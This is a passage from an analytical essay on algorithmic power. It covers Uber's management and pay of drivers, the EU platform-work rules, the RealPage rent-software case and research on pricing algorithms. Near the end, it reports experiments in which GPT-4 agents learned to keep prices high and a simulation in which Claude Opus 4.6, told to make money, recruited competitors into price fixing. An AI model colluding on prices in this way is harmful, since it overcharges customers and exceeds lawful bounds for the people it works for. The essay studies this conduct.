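TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them or offer changes. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue, but the Commission opened the investigation more than two years ago and has yet to fine the company under the Act. The Commission wants changes that go well beyond an opt-out. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, TikTok would have to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls easier to find. The Commission also considers the "not interested" button ineffective, and one official complained that the old recommendations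 return after people press it. If the Commission succeeds, a public authority will have overruled a platform on what its ranking may count, which users cannot do through the app's settings.

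## Ride-hailing apps: managing workers by algorithm

Unlike someone who closes X's feed, a driver who stops using Uber's software loses the income he earns through it. The software assigns his trips, sets his pay, records his ratings and helps decide whether he keeps his account. Researchers call managing workers this way "algorithmic management". Drivers know that Uber has power over them, but they know much less about how it uses that power.

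### One trip, from offer to rating

A driver in London opens the app and waits, unpaid, until a program matches him with a passenger. His phone then shows an offer with a price, which he accepts or declines. The other details drivers can see have varied. A 2016 study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, which Muldoon and Raekstad discuss in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, found that Uber drivers saw the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't tell whether a trip would leave them somewhere inconvenient.

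Uber used to calculate British fares from the distance and duration of the trip and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. At the later rate, a driver whose passenger paid £20 knew they would receive £15. In February 2023 the company announced dynamic pricing in London, and it had extended the system across the UK by that summer. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that the passenger's price and the driver's fee now vary independently. Both depend on where and when the trip takes place, how likely each side is to cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

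Uber's app doesn't show drivers what passengers paid, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. Since December 2024 the app has shown drivers Uber's average share for each week, but not its share of any single trip. Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company is focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. If that extends to pay, Uber could offer two drivers different amounts for the same trip without either knowing.

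When the trip ends, the passenger rates the driver out of five. Drivers in a 2015 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues feared for their jobs when their average fell below 4.7, and one felt "at the mercy of random people".

The driver is free to decline an offer, but he can't be sure what will happen if he does. Older studies of the apps found that a high acceptance rate could earn a driver guaranteed hourly pay, and that a low one could lead to a review or to deactivation (the closing of his account). Drivers also suspect that the system sends fewer offers to those who decline. One told Binns and colleagues that when the offers stop coming, he wonders whether it is because he rejected the last two, and decides he had better take the next one "whether it suits me or not". Uber may not penalise refusals in this way, but it gains his compliance because he thinks it might, much as people subject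 to a master flatter him and try to anticipate his wishes.

### How Muldoon and Raekstad argue that drivers are dominated

*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* starts from the republican definition of domination and adds Pettit's point that even a small penalty is interference. Someone choosing between X, Y and Z faces a different choice once another party has made Z slightly worse, even if he still picks Z. By this standard, a driver who can decline a trip without penalty has a better set of options than one who must wait an extra half hour after declining.

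Muldoon and Raekstad note that bosses in ordinary workplaces control what workers know, decide who does which task and how, and assess performance and reward or punish it. In app work, software does much of this. It withholds information about trips, changes pay from moment to moment to bring drivers onto the road or keep them there, and turns passengers' ratings into rewards and penalties. It can do this more often and in finer detail than any supervisor could. They conclude that the apps have increased the power to interfere with workers and weakened workers' ability to resist it, so that some app workers are more dominated than permanent employees.

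The company's power over drivers is uncontrolled for several reasons. The company writes the terms and can change how it calculates pay without the drivers' agreement. Messages go mostly one way, and drivers who complain often get a template reply. They lack the data and computing power to check the company's pay calculations. Labour law might protect them from unfair dismissal, but companies often avoid it by classifying drivers as independent contractors. A promise from the company to behave better would not help, because the company could break it, just as a kind master could turn cruel.

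Muldoon and Raekstad attribute the domination to the owners and managers rather than the algorithm. The owners and managers count as a group agent because they share an intention to run the work in this way. The software is part of what the two philosophers call a socio-technical system, which also includes the contracts, the property rights and the law that backs them. Even if the software someday needed no human attention, Muldoon and Raekstad would still blame the owners and managers, who chose to install it and keep it running. They mention a fictional lawgiver who rules through automata and then dies, but take no general position on whether a system can dominate people with no agent behind it.

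Muldoon and Raekstad point to worker-owned platforms as evidence that the technology itself is not to blame. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has its own program for matching couriers with orders and calculating routes. Its members can decide together how fast a delivery should be and what the program should optimise. This is a reasonable argument that ownership matters, although Muldoon and Raekstad mostly describe what co-operatives could do and offer little evidence of how they work in practice.

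Their treatment of price changes is less convincing. If an app interferes with a driver by paying £8 for a trip that paid £10 yesterday, then a supermarket interferes with a farmer whenever it offers him less for his carrots, and "domination" again covers too much. The argument works better when it relies on dependence. A cut in pay threatens a driver's freedom to the extent that he can't earn the money elsewhere, and the app's power to close his account threatens it most.

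The comparison with human bosses is also weaker than they suggest. A supervisor can make concessions that a program won't, but he can also bully people and play favourites. Software doesn't have to be strict, either. Kalle Kusk and Claus Bossen, whom Binns and colleagues cite, found that workers considered the Wolt delivery app's management less harsh than Uber's. On a republican view, though, even a lenient app may dominate its workers, as a kind master still dominates his slaves.

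### What happened to pay

UK data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for app workers, requested this data on behalf of Uber drivers, and 258 drivers gave their records to Binns and colleagues. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with the organisation for two years and chose what to measure with the drivers' help, including at a workshop with 15 of them. Because the records came from Uber's own systems, they included passengers' fares. They had no trip numbers linking fares to payments, so the researchers had to match the two by time.

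Hourly pay depends on what counts as an hour of work. Uber counts the time drivers spend going to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time they spend logged in and ready to accept a trip, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
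| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% | none |
| Uber's takings per trip hour, after the driver's pay | £8.47 | £11.70 | +38% |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not account for fuel, insurance or drivers' other costs. The figures for Uber's takings compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues do not state whether they adjusted the takings for inflation, which was high between the two periods.

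Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. The share of their working time that was paid, roughly estimated by dividing hourly pay including waiting time by hourly pay excluding it, fell from about 60 percent to about 53 percent. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for their next trip than carrying passengers. One driver said that "it doesn't cost Uber anything to have every one of us on the road".

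Uber's average share of the fare stayed the same while its takings rose, because it takes a larger share of more expensive trips. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 percent, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34 percent. At a fixed 25 percent it would have kept £12.50. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records, and also found that drivers earned less per minute on trips where Uber's share was larger. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it lost money because it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

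Earlier press reports put Uber's share of some fares as high as 47 percent. Uber replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week", and a spokesman said that the company's share had "remained stable for many years". The study supports his claim about the mean share. But Uber's takings can rise 38 percent while its mean share stays stable, and drivers can't tell from a weekly average which trips cost them the most. Unlike the researchers, Uber also subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share when it calculates its weekly figure.

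Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before the change and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell by about 8 percent, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues say this drop is larger than the one in the whole sample, but they report a 14 percent drop there. Probably only the whole-sample figures are adjusted for inflation, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

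The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, with more than 60 details about each, and used them to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below zero means the model did worse than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that the knowledge drivers built up over the years may no longer help them.

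This is the weakest of their findings. A model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing overturned the old patterns. A score of −54 is so extreme that a change in the data might be partly responsible, and Uber did change how it recorded fares in 2022. Models trained on 2023 trips also scored well on 2024 trips, so experienced drivers may be able to learn the new system.

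The study can't show how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the same period and there was no comparison group. Drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may also have more to complain about than the rest of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. The data on Uber's share have a gap for the year just before the change. But the uneven split of fares plainly results from dynamic pricing, because Uber used to take the same percentage of every trip.

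### Choosing hours, switching apps and leaving

An Uber driver can choose when to start and stop work, and can keep a rival's app open at the same time. Hardly anyone in republican theorists' examples of domination could do that. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that workers in the studies they rely on enjoy choosing when and how long to work. This freedom matters a lot to a mother who drives between school runs, for example, but it also makes her more dependent on the apps because she can't take a job with fixed shifts instead.

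Competition between apps gives more protection. If Uber cuts pay and a rival doesn't, drivers with both apps will take the rival's trips. The pay study may exaggerate how badly drivers do, because it used only Uber's records and may have counted time a driver spent earning through another app as waiting. Competition protects drivers less if the rivals set pay in much the same way, and a driver who moves to another app may have to build up his rating again. He is then in the position the labour republicans described, free to refuse any one employer but not all of them.

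There is little evidence on how much drivers would lose by leaving a platform. Drivers at the workshop mentioned the expense of getting set up on the platform, and one said they had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". But fifteen drivers with links to a campaign group are not a representative sample. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited in Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. People with decent alternatives rarely accept such terms, but drivers in London may well have better options than these couriers.

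Some of the evidence supports the objection. Drivers at the workshop complained of an influx of new drivers, which one put at 10,000. The newcomers presumably preferred this work to whatever else they could get. Their arrival could also explain the longer waits without any trick in the pricing. But Uber decides how many drivers to take on and doesn't pay them for the hours they spend waiting, so it has little reason to stop recruiting when there isn't enough work for them all.

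Workers can want both flexible hours and a say in their work. A 2024 survey by Nicholas Martindale, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, also cited by Binns and colleagues, found strong support among British platform workers for more labour rights, representation and voice. According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), a large minority of platform workers, more than 40 percent, complained of intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like incentives in a recent report by Eurofound, an EU agency.

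The objection therefore holds for some drivers and fails for others. Uber has little power over a retired man who drives a few evenings a month for extra money. It has much more over someone like the driver in the earlier example of exit costs, who bought a car for the job and would earn 150 a week less elsewhere. Both men choose their hours, but neither can decide what a trip pays or whether his account stays open.

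### The Amsterdam rulings

Drivers have had more success contesting dismissal and secrecy than contesting pay. Supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a group of drivers sued Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, in the Netherlands under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023.

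One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that a program first checked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. In 2021 a lower court had not accepted that Uber suspended drivers without human input, as Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reported. The appeal court sided with three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained what difference its staff had made, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given the three a chance to tell their side. According to Eurofound's summary, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that the human reviews were only "a symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed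 him before closing his account.

The drivers also wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the probability of fraud. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three cases, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court granted most of these requests. The companies had to disclose which factors their systems considered and how much weight each carried overall, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could withhold some details as trade secrets.

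Metikoš objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, whereas the Austrian data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020. Under this limit, a company can avoid both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them by having a competent person make the final decision. A real review is better for the driver than a symbolic one, but the reviewer still works for Uber and may rely heavily on the program's output.

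In October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in the cases of two dismissed drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber had argued that its trade secrets meant it should not have to tell them more. The courts could order Uber to explain itself and make it pay for refusing, but the drivers gained no say in how it matches them or sets their pay.

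### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) closes the gap that Metikoš identified. It lets workers demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid explaining a decision by having a person approve it.

The directive requires a platform to tell workers, by their first day, which kinds of decision its systems make, what data those systems use, which factors matter most and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. The platform must tell them again before making changes that affect their working conditions. A driver could then learn whether declining trips reduces his offers. But the directive doesn't require the platform to show him what each passenger paid. According to Binns and colleagues, a Colorado law does require apps to disclose the fare before a driver accepts a trip.

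The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data on them when they are off duty, or to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give him written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate him. Employees who oversee the systems must have the authority to overrule them, and the directive protects these employees from dismissal for doing so. A platform may not dismiss workers for using their rights under the directive. If a worker presents facts suggesting that it did, the platform must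 generally prove it had other grounds.

The provisions on explanation and review exclude "business users", a category from an earlier EU regulation that covers people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their own business. This category may include some drivers whom the law treats as genuinely self-employed, so a driver's rights can depend on employment status.

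If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the European Union's directive requires the law to presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees have rights such as a minimum wage, sick pay and protection from arbitrary dismissal. Human Rights Watch cites a European Commission estimate that roughly a fifth of the EU's platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed. Human Rights Watch also wants national laws to guarantee pay for waiting time, which the directive doesn't do.

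These rules appeal to republicans mainly because they don't depend on a company's goodwill. Courts can order platforms to hand over evidence, and data protection authorities can fine them. Platforms must let workers communicate with one another privately, which should make organising easier. Workers can also take their ratings with them, which could make it easier to leave, although rival apps don't have to consider those ratings. Workers have less power over pay. A platform must inform and consult their representatives before it substantially changes its automated systems, but the representatives can't veto a new pricing formula.

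Few drivers have all of these rights yet, because member states first have to write them into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on an EUobserver survey. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and listed eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

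A country that missed the deadline may still protect platform workers. 444 reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. A new law could also harm workers. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted by Europinione, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a pretext to weaken labour law in other sectors.

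The European Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a different directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of this directive. It will not apply to the UK drivers whose pay Binns and colleagues studied, because the UK has left the EU.

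## Rent-setting software: coordinating a market without open agreement

Uber sets prices on its own platform, whereas RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, recommends rents to landlords who are supposed to compete with one another. Landlords use its pricing programs for nearly one in four apartments in American multifamily housing, according to an estimate in the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). Tenants in these apartments may never have heard of RealPage.

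### What the Justice Department alleged

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage under antitrust law. The federal case against the company ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the claims below.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of occupancy. Much of it came directly from the software landlords used to collect rent and manage leases. Landlords can look up their rivals' advertised rents, but they can't normally see what those rivals' tenants agreed to pay or how many of them will leave.

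In the newer program, one model estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment at a particular property, and two others estimated how likely current tenants were to renew. The program combined these estimates with other inputs to predict supply and demand, took account of how many leases the landlord wanted to sign, and recommended a rent for each floor plan. It then priced the individual apartments.

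Rules called guardrails could override this calculation. According to the complaint, competitors' data set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, but the software could go above the ceiling and never below the floor. If the floor was $1,400 and the ceiling $1,800, strong demand could raise the recommendation to $1,850, but weak demand could never lower it to $1,350. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

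Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the complaint, as summarised in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), alleges that RealPage made this difficult and time-consuming and encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically. RealPage's pricing advisers allegedly acted as a "check and balance" on property managers. The company also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. Fortune (2024), citing the complaint, quotes a RealPage executive as seeing a "greater good in everybody succeeding".

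RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". Its lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, that the company believes its use of data has lowered rents and vacancies. In a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the company says it helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

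### Why landlords undercut each other

Suppose two landlords own identical buildings of 100 apartments on the same street. Each can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month, and each occupied apartment costs $500 a month to run. To keep the arithmetic simple, every lease lasts one month. The table gives the first landlord's results.

| First landlord charges | Rival charges $1,500 | Rival charges $1,600 |
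|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 82 tenants, $82,000 profit | 98 tenants, $98,000 profit |
| $1,600 | 64 tenants, $70,400 profit | 80 tenants, $88,000 profit |

The first landlord earns more by charging $1,500, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both charge $1,500 and earn $82,000 each, although each would earn $88,000 if both charged $1,600.

The two landlords could avoid undercutting each other if each expected the other to retaliate. A landlord who undercuts gains $10,000 in the first month, but if his rival then matches him, he earns $6,000 less each month than he would have at the higher rent. Two months of matching wipe out the gain. Tenants are better off when the rival is slow to notice the cut, as he may be if it is a private discount. Pooled data on signed leases could make such discounts much easier to detect.

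A shared adviser could also lead both landlords to charge $1,600, without their ever speaking to each other. If the adviser is set to maximize their combined profit, it recommends that rent to both, because together they make $176,000 when both charge it, $168,400 when only one does, and $164,000 when neither does. Either landlord could still make $98,000 by rejecting the advice while the other follows it, so the scheme works only if they usually accept. The allegations about automatic acceptance are therefore as important as the ones about data.

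### How much the software added to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compiled data on which management companies had adopted pricing software, along with their buildings' rents and occupancy, from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software made rents more responsive to the market, lower in downturns and higher in recoveries, which supports part of RealPage's defence.

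Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether landlords with the same software were also competing less with one another. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, which implies a different markup for each theory of how landlords behave. Markups should be fairly small if each landlord maximises his own profit, and larger if landlords with the same software maximise their joint profit. Subtracting the markup from the rent gives the landlord's implied costs, and tests of this kind favour the theory that implies more believable costs, which here was joint profit maximisation. They estimate that this raised the average markup by $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

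Nobody observed the landlords coordinating, so the result depends on the accuracy of the demand model and on the assumption about how landlords without the software set rents. That assumption matters because some of the difference between the two groups could come from skill rather than coordination. The data end before the sharp rise in rents after the pandemic.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, reached a higher figure in December 2024 by a different route. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts from two of Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier estimates. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 4.79 percent of its demand. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93 percent, because renters have nowhere cheaper to go. The Council drew a straight line between these two numbers according to the share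 of apartments using the software. Where a quarter of them use it, the figure is

4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.08

In the standard formula, a landlord's most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is one divided by the price elasticity of demand for its apartments. The markup rises from about 20.9 to 24.5 percent of the rent, which raises the rent by about 5 percent if costs stay the same. The Council itself estimated that the software added an average of about $70 a month to the rent of apartments priced with it, or $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023.

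The Council's figure is weaker evidence of coordination than Calder-Wang and Kim's because the Council assumed that landlords with the software coordinate and calculated what that would cost renters. The Council also acknowledges that its measure of renters' sensitivity to price doesn't change as rents rise. Renters usually become more sensitive at higher prices, so the estimate may be too high.

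Even $25 may seem small if landlords were coordinating. One explanation, which the business news site PYMNTS attributes to the researchers Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, is that a nearly full building can't take many of its rival's tenants. Suppose both buildings in the example were 95 percent full at $1,600. Each landlord would earn $104,500. A landlord who undercut the other could fill his last five apartments but would earn only $100,000, so he would keep the rent at $1,600 even without an adviser. In a severe housing shortage, landlords therefore gain less from coordinating, because rents are already high without it.

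Prosecutors also cited a landlord who, according to ProPublica, raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software. Nobody can say how much of that increase was due to RealPage without knowing how rents changed in similar buildings over the same months.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The adviser in the example knows that both landlords are its clients. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that two separate programs can learn to charge high prices without an adviser or any instruction to cooperate.

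Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous round. That gave it 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. An estimate, Q, represented the long-run profit from charging that price. After every round the program revised one entry:

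new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. At first the programs often tried prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

In the main experiment, the programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. For the two landlords, who would each earn $82,000 under competition and $88,000 under full coordination, that would mean about $87,100 each if they did equally well. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The programs had learned to retaliate, which makes undercutting unprofitable, so the other cut its price too. Both then gradually returned to the old price.

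The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take many centuries at one price a day. The market also stayed stable throughout, with no new competitors. The same four economists later distinguished genuine collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay too much in both cases, but better software would fix only the spurious kind.

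Some evidence comes from a real market, German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred from sudden changes in pricing behaviour which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by more than a quarter when both did. That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone.

Language models learn much faster. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market, told each to maximise its long-run profit, and let it leave notes for itself between rounds. Within 300 rounds, prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the researchers told the agents not to undermine profitability than when they told them that lower prices usually sell more. Neither set of instructions mentioned collusion, but the agents wrote about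 avoiding price wars in their notes. A shop owner could write either instruction without knowing that it would affect whether her software competes.

In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation of rival vending-machine businesses, one of them run by a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Told to do whatever it took to make money, the model wrote to its competitors and recruited them into fixing prices. An investigator could read those messages, but Fish and colleagues' agents never communicated, so in a real market their rivals and customers would have seen only prices.

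### A cartel, a master or a side effect?

The Justice Department treated the RealPage case as an old offence committed with new tools. The American Antitrust Institute describes the company's alleged role as an "algorithmic cartel manager". If the allegations are true, the description fits well, because landlords gave their private data to a common adviser, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and understood that the software would bring their prices into line. According to the complaint, RealPage and its clients described this with a phrase about a rising tide and "all ships".

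But the alleged scheme was looser than a classic cartel. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains why the federal court in Tennessee that heard the renters' lawsuits did not treat it as ordinary price-fixing. The landlords had joined at different times, did not communicate directly, did not leave every decision to the software, and had no way to punish anyone who stopped cooperating. American courts condemn ordinary price-fixing automatically, but this court chose to weigh the harm to competition against any benefits, which makes a case harder to win. In December 2024 a federal court in Washington state applied the automatic rule to similar claims against Yardi, another software company.

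Rent-setting software arguably helps landlords dominate tenants by weakening competition, one of the main checks a tenant has on her landlord. Suppose she pays $1,600 a month and moving would cost her $1,200. If the building across the street charges $1,500, she would recover the cost of moving within a year, so her landlord has a reason to treat her decently. If both buildings use the same software and charge $1,600, moving would save her nothing, so her landlord can treat her worse before she leaves. She is also likely to misunderstand the source of this pressure, because she thinks she is comparing competitors' offers and cannot know that one program may have recommended both rents.

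Even so, RealPage has less power over a tenant than this suggests. It can't evict her, and it can't raise her rent if her landlord refuses. An extra $25 on a $1,500 rent is less than 2 percent, which is more like an overcharge than domination. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. That is a large share, but tenants can still look among the other two thirds. The claim of domination is strongest where landlords use the same software for most suitable apartments nearby and a tenant can't easily move, perhaps because of a child's school or a poor credit record.

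High rents could also be a structural effect that no single agent directs. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information can change prices even if every landlord still pursues only his own profit. A landlord who learns that demand is strong across the city will charge more without any wish to help his rivals. As Calvano and colleagues showed, two programs can also learn to keep prices high even though neither owner asked for it.

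This last reading is the least convincing for RealPage, because a single company designed the guardrails, allegedly understood what they did, and could rewrite them. It would much better describe a city where each landlord had bought a separate learning program, because tenants would pay more and there would be no managers who could be ordered to stop coordinating. If the allegations are true, the evidence on RealPage best supports a loose cartel that weakened one of tenants' protections against their landlords and dominated at most some tenants.

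### What the law forbids in late 2026

The Justice Department announced its settlement with RealPage in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May 2026, when *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the decision. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement has no financial penalty, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*.

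With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to calculate rents. It can still train its models on such data, but only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. It must let recommendations fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling, and the landlord must choose that percentage. It can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations or obstruct them when they refuse. The government may inspect the company's code and chooses a monitor, who serves for three years and can be extended for another 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

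These terms address the alleged scheme directly, but they still allow landlords to use the same software and RealPage to feed it rivals' public prices. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed only their rival's last price to learn to avoid competing. The settlement also doesn't require landlords to tell tenants that software recommended their rent.

The government has also pursued RealPage's clients. Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination* reports that Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed in July 2026 to stop using software that relies on competitors' confidential data. Three other landlords had already settled. Atkins (2026), in *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*, reported in June that LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, had agreed to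 pay nine states $7 million.

Renters' own lawsuits have brought in far more. In October 2026, the court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented at properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month held throughout that period, renters overpaid by about $8.9 billion, roughly 25 times the settlement. The comparison is crude because Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019 and the renters could have lost at trial.

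Some lawmakers have decided not to rely on lawsuits. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law is inadequate for schemes like the one alleged against RealPage, and that new laws should target their essential features without burdening the rest. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software, which illustrates the gap. Guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that the licences alone did not restrain competition.

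Rico (2025) reported that by November 2025 the governors of California and New York had signed laws against shared pricing software, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle had passed their own. San Francisco was the first city to act, in 2024. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids companies to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to coerce anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the opening stage of a case.

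New York's law applies only to housing, but it is stricter. It bans software that collects rental data from two or more landlords and uses them to recommend rents, even if the data are public. This goes beyond the federal settlement. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment.

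## Algorithmic regulation and China's health codes: governing by score

In 2013 the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments regulate society much as Uber regulates its drivers. Taxi inspectors write rules in advance and check whether drivers follow them, while Uber collects ratings from passengers and drops drivers with low ratings. O'Reilly believed that such data, combined with a reputation system, could do a better job than any amount of government regulation. A driver who dislikes the ratings can look for other work, but few people can easily leave their country.

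### A thermostat for a population

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) sets out what a state would need to govern this way. O'Reilly asked for a clear outcome, real-time measurements of progress towards it, and a way to adjust the rules in response. Engineers build control systems from the same parts. A thermostat, for example, has a target temperature, a sensor and a switch for the boiler. It keeps comparing the room's temperature with the target and correcting the difference.

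Applied to people, the loop has five steps.

1. The state gives each person a permanent identity number and links records to it, such as taxes, payments, court judgments, locations and other people's ratings.
2. A program turns the records into a score for how well the person's behaviour matches the target.
3. The score affects something she wants, such as a loan, a job or a seat on a fast train.
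4. She changes her behaviour to protect her score, and the system records the change.
5. The program or its operators adjust the rule if the population is not moving towards the target.

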